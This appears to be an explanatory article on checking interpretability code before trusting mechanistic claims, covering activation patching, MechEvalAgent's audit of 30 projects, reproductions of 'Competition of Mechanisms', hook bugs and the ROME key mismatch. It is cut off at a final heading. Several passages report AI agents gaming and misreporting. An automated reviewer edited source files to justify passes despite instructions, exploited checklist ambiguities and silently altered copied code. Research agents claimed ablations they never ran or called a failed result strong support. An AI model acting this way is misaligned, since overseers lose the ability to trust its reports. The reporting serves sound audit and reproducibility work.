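# Auditing and reproducing interpretability code before accepting a claim about a model's mechanism

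## What lies between a model and a claim about its mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model learns its internal procedure during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The resulting procedure is spread across those numbers without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of recovering it into three steps: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. A mechanistic claim is a statement that a particular internal part of a model carries out a particular step of its computation.

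A claim about a model's mechanism rests on numbers produced by a program, not on direct observation. The program runs the model, intervenes on its internals, records what changes and reduces the records to a handful of numbers. A reader can then ask whether the program computed the quantity that the paper names and, if so, whether that quantity supports the claim. Implementation trust is justified confidence that the program computed the named quantity. It helps to keep the two questions separate, because a claim can be false even when the code is correct, or true despite a bug.

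### One claim, from the prompt to the paper

One example of such a claim is "this attention head supplies the correct name", which simplifies a result by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

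The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers. Every layer then adds to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. An activation is any value the model computes for a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next. An attention head is a unit that moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at some tokens and writing to it at another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and "head 9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. Because each head adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can swap one head's output without changing the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

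At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, here Mary's minus John's. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt where the difference is 3.56, the model gives Mary about e^3.56, or 35, times the probability of John.

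The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has two advantages over the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that components add to logits, while the same addition to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. However, it also goes up if an intervention merely lowers the logit for "John".

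Even a simple measure such as accuracy needs a definition. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked Mary above John on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is 79.7%. Both figures could be right, because ranking the correct name above one other name is easier than ranking it above every token in the vocabulary, and the prompts may also differ.

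### Patching one head

A high logit difference doesn't show which head produced it. The standard way to find out is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. The second run uses a prompt that lacks the information of interest. Wang and colleagues replaced the two names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer.

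The experiment takes three passes through the model. The numbers below are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean prompt (Mary, John, John) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt (Alice, Bob, Charlie) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean prompt, with head 9.9's output copied from the corrupted run | 14.1 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

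Swapping the head's output lowers the logit difference by 1.1, or 31% of the original 3.5, so on this prompt the model needed something that head 9.9 normally writes. The experimenter could also copy the head's clean output into the corrupted run and measure how much of the 3.5 it restores. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments. Patching into the clean run tests whether the activation was necessary, while patching into the corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient, so the results can differ.

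Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant called path patching, in which the swapped output reaches the final logits directly, without passing through other heads. Averaged over many prompts, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 each produced a large drop. That alone would not show that a head "supplies the correct name", so they also measured the heads' attention to the correct name, which averaged 0.59. Finally, they fed name tokens through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The claim about head 9.9 therefore rests on three measurements, each with its own code.

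A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), for example, has 26 attention heads. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing each component's contribution with zero, an average or a value from another input. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains. For the IOI circuit, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, the figure people usually quote.

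### Four places where the code can depart from the specification

A specification is a statement, in prose or mathematics, of what an experiment should compute. For head 9.9, it might be "the average drop in logit difference, over the IOI prompts, when the head's output at the last token comes from the matching three-name prompt". Each phrase corresponds to some lines of code, which can be wrong even when the specification is correct.

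The *analysis runner* is the program that loads the model and inputs, performs the interventions and records the results. It might patch head 9.8 when the text names a different head, or patch every token position when the text names only the last. It might also write the new value into a copy that the model never reads, in which case the measured effect is exactly zero and can be mistaken for a real null result.

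The *baseline* is the condition that a measured effect is compared with. In the table, the drop of 1.1 is relative to the unpatched clean run. If the code had mistakenly subtracted from the corrupted run's 0.0, the same patched run would have shown a rise of 2.4 instead of a drop.

*Aggregation* is the rule that turns per-example measurements into the reported number. Suppose one prompt has a logit difference of 4 in the full model and 2 in the circuit, and another has 1 in both. The circuit recovers 60% of the logit difference if we average over prompts before dividing, but 75% if we divide for each prompt and then average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the order substantially changes the score of the IOI circuit.

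*Batch identity* is the record of which examples produced a stored result, including their order, pairing and padding. Programs process prompts in batches and store the activations as unlabelled rows of numbers. Wang and colleagues pair each IOI prompt with a three-name counterpart and average only within a sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. If one of the lists is shuffled, the program still runs, but the prompts are mismatched. One defence is to identify items by their content. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fingerprint computed from each image file to verify that two prompts share a photograph.

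### Wrong code and wrong inference

An implementation error means that the code did not compute the stated quantity. The *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes a clear example from a neighbouring field that tests models on images and text together. The benchmark compared two prompt conditions, A and B, but a mistake in the code that attached prompts to conditions changed the comparison that ran. The output folders and analysis columns were still labelled A and B, so someone checking the files would have seen a balanced experiment.

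In a method error, by contrast, the code computes exactly what the paper states, but that quantity does not support the claim, so debugging cannot help. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated all of their name-supplying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The drop was small because other heads, which normally do not do this job, took it over, so it would be wrong to conclude that the ablated heads hardly matter.

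Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough and removing one changes nothing. They cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a head with an effect of 1.0 would appear to have an effect of 0.3. If two parts must both work, as in an AND gate, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, even though that part matters. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, which is a sensible first guess but is wrong when the parts form an AND gate.

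Missing controls and coding errors need different remedies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that explanations of small circuits can mislead when key validity checks are missing, and offers a tool in which a language model reads the written explanation and looks for evidence of each check. Such a tool might well catch a missing control, but it can't catch swapped labels in the code, because it reads only the explanation.

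A third kind of discrepancy comes from semantic ambiguity, which occurs when a competent reader can take prose or code to describe two or more different computations. If a paper describes a result only as "the average percentage recovered", then both 60% and 75% in the example above fit that description. The program is neither correct nor incorrect until someone settles which computation the author intended.

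### Running it again, writing it again, trying it elsewhere

A reader who doubts the figure for head 9.9 could download and run the original code, which is called a rerun. Even this can be difficult. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of 30 research outputs, largely because of execution errors. A successful rerun only establishes that the code yields the number, since it would repeat any mistake in the code, such as patching the wrong head.

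She could also write an independent reimplementation, which is a new program written from the specification without using the original code. The same mistake is unlikely to appear in both programs, although it can if they call the same faulty library or both programmers misread the same sentence. If the two numbers disagree, the bug may be in either program, or the specification may be ambiguous.

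Finally, she could try the experiment on new data or a new model. This is replication, and it tests how far the finding extends. Wang and colleagues made a preliminary attempt on GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. Again only a few heads directly influenced the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. The larger model may just do something more complicated, so this result is no reason to think the code for GPT-2 small was faulty.

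Usage varies. Bai and colleagues call a fresh attempt at the same experiment "replication" and put new models and new data under "generalizability", so readers should check what a paper means by a successful replication. Some tests are hybrids. *Mechanist* (2026) gave AI systems the central claim of each of 16 interpretability papers without access to the paper or its code, so they had to design an experiment as well as program it. Human judges rated the best system at 92.2% for executing experiments and 83.3% for designing them. Agreement from such a test supports the claim, but disagreement is hard to interpret because the new experiment may be worse than the original.

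### Why a wrong number looks normal

When most software fails, someone can notice. If a payroll program pays a clerk a million pounds, the mistake is obvious because people know roughly what the clerk should earn. Nobody knows the true effect of head 9.9 before the experiment that measures it, so a wrong result is harder to spot. A crash is still easy to notice, but a silent failure, which raises no exception and yields a plausible number, can be missed.

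A language model trained on text does not come with a known correct circuit to compare a claim against. Researchers can get one by compiling a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer, but Miller and colleagues found that even in such models, the "correct" set of connections depended on which values the ablation substituted for the removed ones.

Nearly any result can be given a plausible explanation. If patching head 9.9 causes a large drop in the logit difference, the explanation is that the head supplies the name. If the drop is small, perhaps several heads share the work, or backup heads compensated. Even a rise can be explained, because Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push against the correct name, and they speculated that such heads help the model hedge its predictions. A flipped sign in the analysis code would therefore make a name-supplying head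 look like a known type of head that already has a tentative explanation. A second measurement protects their finding from this error because it does not use the patching code. The weights of those two heads write the negative of the input name 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head.

Good overall scores protect less against a wrong claim about mechanism than they seem to. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the opposing heads, and it scored about as well on faithfulness as the full one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single copying task, varying how common the input tokens were in the training data. Connections found with one set of tokens worked on the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest.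 The circuits still had visibly different connections, so such differences alone don't show that a model handles rare and common tokens by separate mechanisms.

A finding of "no real difference" could come from a test that is not sensitive enough to detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore built a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by direct ablation in six of them that the rules relied on different components. They then ran the same circuit-finding code, and it detected the difference.

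## What does running the code reveal that reading the paper does not?

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it. Bai and colleagues point out that even when the code is public, reviewers often lack the time or resources to run it, so they can miss silent failures. Bai's team built MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer that runs the code, and tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research.

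### An automated reviewer

MechEvalAgent consists of several agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Human researchers wrote ten of the 30 outputs and published them as code repositories alongside their papers. AI agents produced the other 20. For ten of these, the agent had to test a hypothesis from an established paper, such as the one on the IOI circuit. For the other ten, it had to investigate an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

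The reviewer answers 23 yes-or-no questions. Nine concern coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code carries out every step of the plan. Eleven concern reproducibility, and three concern whether the finding or method carries over to at least one new case.

To check reproducibility, one agent goes through the code block by block, testing whether each block runs and whether it implements the computation described. Another agent then starts from the plan and the code and tries to reproduce the results. It does not see the report, because it might copy the expected numbers. A separate agent compares the new numbers with the original ones, and a deviation of more than 5% counts as a failure.

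Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and marked an item as failed if any run failed it. By that rule, 28 of the 30 outputs (93%) had at least one reproducibility failure, 24 (80%) had at least one coherence failure, and three (10%) failed to generalise. Three authors also applied the same checklists by hand. One person reviewed each output, which took 2.2 hours on average.

### What the failures looked like

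One AI agent studied how a language model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The results differed because a line of code, which the report did not mention, kept only the first 20 examples. The human judge found nothing wrong with this project.

Rerunning the original program would have given 0.66 again. The discrepancy appeared because the second agent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset, so this test was closer to an independent reimplementation than to a rerun. The circuit scored better on the full dataset, so the error had weakened the evidence for the claim.

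Another agent tried to recover the IOI circuit and found that its version retained -4.2% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% for the published circuit. The negative value means that the circuit alone gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one, yet the agent wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was relying on a memory of the published work. This contradiction could be seen without running any code, because the number was already in the agent's records. The low number is harder to explain. The agent may have chosen the wrong heads, or chosen reasonable ones and then made a mistake in the code that ablates the rest.

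In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the claimed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. MechEvalAgent cited that figure as evidence against the circuit's importance, while the human judge wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

The code sometimes shows that a reported experiment was never run, which a reader could not tell from the report alone. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Tan, describes an agent whose "validation" step on an IOI-style problem never ran the model and only checked whether each component appeared in a list the agent already had. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not.

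The human-written repositories had problems too. In January 2026, the repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two sets of experiments: an analysis of the model's activations and a test of robustness to attacks. The repository for another paper, on how models track the beliefs of characters in a story, contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing closing brace. Neither problem makes a result false. The brace is easy to fix, but a reader who wants to check the attack results would have to write that experiment from scratch.

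Reading the code can also show that a criticism of the researcher is unfounded. In a project on uncertainty, the human judge objected that the agent had switched to a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. The code switched models only if the intended one failed to load.

### What the 93% counts

The failure rates for individual items, converted here from percentages to numbers of outputs, show why "over 90% fail" does not mean that over 90% of the claims are false.

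| Requirement | Outputs that failed it, of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Main results come with a measure of uncertainty | 24 |
| Every block of code runs without error | 22 |
| The code correctly implements the described computation | 20 |
| No block merely repeats another | 19 |
| Every block serves the project's goal | 11 |
| Replicated numbers fall within 5% of the original | 11 |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 7 |
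| The report justifies its choices and conclusions | 7 |
| The report's conclusions match its own results | 1 |
| The replication reaches the same conclusion | 1 |

An output is counted among the 28 if it fails even one item, for example because it contains copy-pasted code or an error message from a missing package. AI agents often hit such an error early, inspected the data and fixed the problem in the next block, but the broken block still counts as a failure. Only one of the 30 replications reached a different conclusion.

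The requirement closest to implementation trust is that the code correctly implements the described computation, including indexing, formulas, patching and data handling. Twenty failures out of 30 is a lot, but the figure does not distinguish a slip in an exploratory block from one that changed a reported number. The 11 outputs whose numbers moved by more than 5% are a better guide to how often something visible went wrong, though a small error in a formula could move a number by 5% or less.

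The three-run rule also raises the rate. Suppose the reviewer raised a false alarm on 5% of its individual judgments (an invented figure). Eleven reproducibility items and three runs give it 33 chances to raise one. If the alarms were independent, 82% of flawless outputs would fail at least one item. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the three runs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on most items. When Bai and colleagues instead required two failing runs out of three, more items passed and agreement with the human judges rose to 89%.

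Missing measures of uncertainty explain the 80% coherence failure rate. Twenty-four outputs had a coherence failure, and 24 reported no measure of uncertainty, which counts as one. These must be the same 24. They include all 20 AI-generated projects and four of the ten human repositories. Leaving out error bars is a fault because a reader can't tell whether a difference between 0.66 and 0.72 is noise, but it doesn't affect whether the code computed the right quantity.

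The agreement of 29 replications with the original also doesn't show that 29 of the 30 claims are true, because a replicating agent that works from the same plan and code can inherit their mistakes. The 30 outputs don't represent the published literature either, because Bai and colleagues chose the tasks and AI agents did two thirds of the work. However, the human repositories passed only slightly more of the items (79%, against 75% and 76% for the two kinds of AI project).

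### Reading the report, reading the code, running it

The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 others. The paper's charts of the same comparison imply about 69 shared failures and 68 new ones, and Bai and colleagues do not explain the difference. Many of the extra failures may involve redundant code, because the agent and the humans agreed on redundancy only 30 to 40% of the time. The agent counted a block as redundant if it was a copy applied to a new input, and the humans did not.

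One of the 20 failures that only humans caught occurred in a project on multilingual instructions. An agent reported that a neuron had an average supporting effect of +0.13 over the full task, but the figure came from the translation task alone. The claim was false even if every individual measurement was correct.

To find out how much running the code contributes, Bai and colleagues also tested a version of the reviewer that saw only the final report and another that could read the whole repository but not run it. The figures below are rates of agreement with the human judges.

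| Version | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reviewer | 89% | 81% | 81% |
| Report only | 85% | 26% | 24% |
| Repository, without running it | not tested | 57% | 20% |

According to the paper's summary, agreement falls to about 45% on average without code or execution, but the results differ widely between columns. For coherence, the report alone was nearly enough, partly because a reader can see missing error bars without opening any code. But the report-only version flagged no outputs for a mismatch between plan and code, while the full reviewer flagged seven. For reproducibility, access to the code raised agreement from 26% to 57%, and running it raised agreement further to 81%. Many of the useful discoveries therefore require reading the code, but only some require running it. Anyone who reads the code can see the line that kept 20 examples,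 although they might overlook it until they notice a second number that doesn't match.

The reviewer that could not run code failed 87 to 90% of outputs on the generalisability items, against 3 to 10% for the full reviewer. Part of this gap comes from the rules of the test, because an output passes if someone verifies the finding on at least one new example, and a reviewer that cannot run code cannot do that. The full reviewer's standard was also low, since it sometimes checked only whether early layers played a similar role in a new model, which the human judges thought insufficient.

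The human judgments are not a neutral standard either, because all three judges co-wrote the paper. Only one judge assessed each output, so nobody measured how often two judges would have agreed. The same judges rated the quality of the agent's assessments at 4.7 out of 5 or higher.

### When the reviewer edits the evidence

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes modified the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, limits on file access, and version control, which records every change. They write that the stricter prompts nearly eliminated the problem. The agent also tended to exploit ambiguities in the checklist to give a pass. They attribute this to Claude Code's reluctance to give negative feedback.

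In a related fault that is harder to notice, the agent was told to copy the exact code and run it, but occasionally ran only selected functions or altered the copy without saying so. If an altered copy produces the published number, the match may be weak evidence about the original program. Version control on the original files would not catch this, so someone also has to compare the copy with the original. Tan admits that the team does not know how to evaluate the evaluator, which is a problem for any automated audit.

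### Two reproductions of one paper

People have also done this work by hand. Two teams at the University of Amsterdam, both with Maria Heuss as last author, reproduced *Competition of Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues on what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google".

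When a prompt contains a false statement, GPT-2 small nearly always copies the false answer from it. Ortu and colleagues traced the outcome to a few attention heads, mainly 10.7 and 11.10, which also lower the correct name's logit in the IOI task. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by 5, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. They concluded that the heads favour facts by suppressing the false statement.

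In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found the experiments spread over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes to work. They rewrote plotting scripts in another programming language and fixed coding errors that had led to mismatched results.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found a fault in the data. According to the original paper, the prompts included only facts that the model completed correctly when no false statement came first. When they ran the prompts, this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, but of only 5,179 of 10,000 for GPT-2 small. So for almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, there was no sign that the model knew the fact that was supposed to compete with the false statement.

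The second team, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), reran the original experiments on the original data in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, and most of the results matched. Like the original paper, they describe the prompts as ones the model could answer correctly. They missed the fault in the data because the same prompts give the same numbers whether or not that description is accurate.

In this case the fault had little effect on the result. On the original 10,000 prompts, Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening the two heads raised true answers from 412 (4%) to 5,032 (50%). On the 6,098 prompts that Dotsinski and colleagues kept after rebuilding and filtering the dataset, the number rose from 304 (5%) to 2,722 (45%). The best multiplier for GPT-2 small was 10, not the 5 stated in the original paper, but using 10 added only 242 true answers.

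Most of the other claims also held for both original models. Attention heads did more to settle the competition than the other components of each layer, and a small number of heads had most of the influence. One claim, that the model stores the fact at the subject of the sentence ("iPhone" in the example), did not hold for Pythia. Dotsinski and colleagues note that the original paper's results for Pythia did not support this claim either, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem without running the code.

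The word "ablation" could have misled someone who tried to reimplement the experiment from Dotsinski and colleagues' paper. It normally means removing something, but the paper uses it for multiplying the attention by 5, which strengthens the heads. Campregher and colleagues also tried a multiplier of zero, which switches off the heads' attention to the false answer, and the number of true answers fell from 412 to 65. A programmer who took "ablation" to mean removal could therefore get 65 true answers instead of the 5,032 produced by multiplying by 5.

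### What changed with new prompts and models

Both teams then varied the experiment. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer on about half of the prompts without any intervention. The original format repeated the sentence word for word, which encouraged copying. The opening word also affected the results. With the heads strengthened, the share of true answers was 31% when the prompt began with "Review" and 50% when it began with "Validate".

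The intervention also worked poorly on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When Dotsinski and colleagues changed the strength of the heads they identified as most influential, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether Llama spreads the work over more heads or their method missed the right ones. That method reads the model's intermediate states as if they were final predictions, and other researchers have questioned its reliability in larger models.

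The most serious problem was in the prompts. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many asked for the maker of a product whose name contains the answer, such as the "Honda Aviator". Campregher and colleagues found the true answer inside the subject in 6,229 of 10,000 prompts. When they strengthened the heads tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. In many of the apparent successes, the model could have copied the answer from the prompt without recalling any fact.

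Campregher and colleagues then tested the explanation by replacing the false statement in the prompt with the true one. If the heads suppress falsehoods, the model should keep giving the true answer when they are strengthened. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of 5 and less than 70% with a multiplier of 10. As a control, the researchers strengthened random heads in the same layers on the original prompts, and the model still mostly copied the false answer at multipliers up to 10. So the effect is specific to these heads, but they appear to suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

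The original paper's mistake was therefore in its method. Its code measured a real effect of the right heads, which the rerun confirmed, but the experiment included no prompts on which "suppresses falsehoods" and "suppresses copying" predict different results. General copy suppression would also explain why heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary" in the IOI task, where the correct answer is a name already mentioned in the prompt.

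## Did the runner perform the intervention it reports?

The code for "Competition of Mechanisms" did at least strengthen the heads that the paper named. Other runners leave the model unchanged, or change the wrong part of it, and still save the logits under the name of the intended intervention.

### How a hook changes an activation

Most interpretability code uses PyTorch, a library that builds a model out of nested parts called modules. Layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a module, and so are the attention block and the feed-forward block (or MLP, which processes each token separately) inside it. During a run, PyTorch calls the modules in order and passes each one's output along. A hook is a function that the experimenter attaches to a module, so that PyTorch calls the function whenever the module runs. A patch with hooks goes like this:

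1. The experimenter runs the donor prompt, which supplies the replacement activation, with a hook that saves a copy of the module's output.
2. She attaches a different hook to the same module and runs the other prompt.
3. Once the module has computed its output, PyTorch calls the hook with that output as an argument.
4. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the module's output. If the hook returns nothing, the original output stays.
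5. The later layers compute from whatever they receive. She reads the logits and removes the hook.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. This hook looks as if it patches the module, and it does nothing:

```python
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output = donor_output   # changes what the name "output" refers to
                            # no return, so the model keeps its own output
```

In Python, the assignment `output = donor_output` only makes the name `output` refer to the donor's tensor (an array of numbers) inside this function. It doesn't change the tensor the model is using. Adding `return donor_output` fixes the hook. So does replacing the assignment with `output[:] = donor_output`, which overwrites the numbers in the model's own tensor.

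Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with the faulty hook would give 144 effects of exactly zero, which the experimenter would probably notice. A partial failure is more dangerous. The hook might work on attention blocks but do nothing on MLPs, because the two return outputs in different formats. The results would then look like evidence that the MLPs play no part in the task.

A hook that changes activations can still change the wrong ones, often because the layer is off by one. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a list of the residual stream at every depth, but the list starts with the token embeddings, so entry 9 is the input to layer 9, not its output. If the hook inserts entry 9 at the output of layer 9, it also erases layer 9's contribution. The resulting number will seem reasonable because the residual stream usually changes only a little from one layer to the next.

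The position can be wrong too. Code often selects the last token with the index -1, which picks out a filler token if the program pads short prompts on the right. Marín (2026) met a related problem in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, which compares how seven models process a question followed by a correct or an incorrect one-token answer. In six models, the internal states came to favour one answer over the other. In Qwen2 1.5B, the measure stayed at 0.50, meaning no preference, at every layer. Marín traces this to Qwen2's tokenizer, which splits several of the answers into pieces, so the code read the model's state partway through the answer. The model's small size is a less likely explanation, because the smaller Llama 3.2 1B did show a preference.

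A runner can patch the wrong tensor. The output of GPT-2's attention block is the sum of the outputs of its 12 heads, so a hook that replaces it patches all 12, even if the results file has a row called "head 9.9". Explicit names for each tensor make this mistake less likely.

### ROME: one key in the derivation, two in the code

The best-documented case of a wrong tensor comes from model editing, which tries to change a fact that a model has learned without retraining it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, rests on a mechanistic claim: that an MLP works like a lookup table. Its first half turns the subject of a sentence into a vector called the key. Its second half, a weight matrix W, turns the key into a value, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To make a model complete "The president of the USA is" with "John Cena", ROME finds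 the key k, computes a value v that produces the new answer, and adds this update to W:

```
Δ = (v − W k) (kᵀ C⁻¹) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)
```

C is a fixed matrix, computed from the keys of other text, that limits the damage to other facts. Multiplying Δ by k cancels the fraction and leaves v − Wk, so the edited matrix maps k to exactly v.

ROME does not take k from a single prompt. It puts several random openings in front of the prompt and averages the keys, so that the edit will also work when the wording changes. But the released code used the averaged key k in some places and the key of the bare prompt, here k₀, in others:

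```
Δ_code = (v − W k₀) (kᵀ C⁻¹) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k₀)
```

This version passes the obvious test because multiplying Δ_code by k₀ cancels the fraction again. The edited matrix therefore gives exactly the right value for the bare prompt, which is the prompt the standard evaluation uses. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the original code made the new fact more probable than the old one 99.92% of the time.

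With one kind of key, the update's denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, behaves like a squared length and stays well above zero for any ordinary key. If the calculation mixes two kinds of key, the denominator measures the overlap between two different vectors, which can be close to zero and make the update enormous.

In early 2024, several teams reported that a single ROME edit could leave a model repeating one word and unable to do other tasks. They presented this collapse as a danger of model editing. Gupta's team called the responsible facts "disabling edits" and first looked for an explanation in the quantity that ROME optimises. They found none there, then checked the code and discovered the mismatched keys. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found and measured the same fault in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*.

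| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, collapsing edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity before any edit | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
| Highest perplexity after a collapsing edit, released code | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Highest perplexity after the same edits, averaged key throughout | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |

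Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 70 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens. In GPT-2-XL, the average numerator was about twice as large for collapsing edits as for ordinary ones, and the denominator was 240 times smaller, so the update was roughly 500 times larger. When Gupta and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the updates were orders of magnitude smaller than the original code's. Using the bare key throughout also prevented the immediate collapse, which suggests that the mismatch caused it, rather than either key on its own.

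Why did the bug destroy the model on some facts and do little harm on others? In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the collapsing facts had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can't receive information from any other token, and its internal state looks unlike those of later tokens. Its bare key therefore lies far from the averaged key, which comes from prompts where other text precedes the subject. When the researchers put random text in front of these subjects, the difference disappeared. Llama 2 normally escapes because its tokenizer adds a special token at the start, and it collapsed too when they removed that token. (The Llama2-7b column in the table covers a rarer type, 21 facts out of 21,919, whose subjects end in a full stop. Matching the keys cured those as well, but nobody has explained them.)

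Correcting the code barely changed the overall score for single edits on the usual benchmark, which went from 89.32 to 92.22 in GPT-J and from 89.35 to 89.18 in GPT-2-XL. The difference became obvious only when Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to the same copy of GPT-J, one after another. The original code then scored 57.53 and the corrected code 80.20.

Both teams released corrected versions, r-ROME and C-ROME, but problems remained. On the facts that used to cause a collapse, C-ROME left GPT-2-XL intact but inserted the new fact only 5.19% of the time. This is because the corrected update guarantees the right value for the averaged key, and the bare prompt's key is very different for these facts. When Yang and colleagues put a random opening in front of the test prompt, success rose to 100%, though it was only 16.88% on paraphrases. Gupta and colleagues still saw models gradually lose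 ability over thousands of edits, which they consider an inherent limit of ROME. The early warnings about editing were therefore partly right, since this decline remained after the code error behind the sudden collapse was fixed.

### A prompt that never changed

The confusion between a name and the object it refers to also explains the failure of the radiology benchmark, where the prompt was the intervention. For four of the five model families, the runner passed the chosen prompt, A or B, directly to the function that made the request. For Claude, it tried to swap the prompt by changing a variable in another file. Simplified, the code did this:

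```python
# pipeline.py
from prompts import DEFAULT_PROMPT       # holds prompt C

# runner.py
import pipeline, prompts
prompts.DEFAULT_PROMPT = PROMPT_A        # pipeline.py still holds prompt C
```

The first file already had its own label for prompt C, so moving the label in `prompts` did not change which prompt the file used. The runner printed "A" or "B", but all 60 Claude requests (30 X-ray studies under two conditions) used prompt C. Any difference between the two sets of Claude reports could therefore only come from variation between calls.

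Nobody kept the requests, so the *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* infers this from the preserved code and the order of its imports. That is good evidence, because Python resolves imported names the same way every time. The audit also found that four of the X-rays reached the models with black and white reversed, because the program ignored a setting in the image files. The audit's author, who had built the benchmark, withdrew every claim about the models' performance and the effect of the prompts.

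According to the audit, testing a single request would have exposed the prompt error before the 60 runs. The test has to check the text the program sends, because printing `prompts.DEFAULT_PROMPT` would have shown the intended prompt A and missed the error. The audit recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) for each request and stopping the run if two conditions that should differ have the same hash.

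### Edits that never reached the scorer

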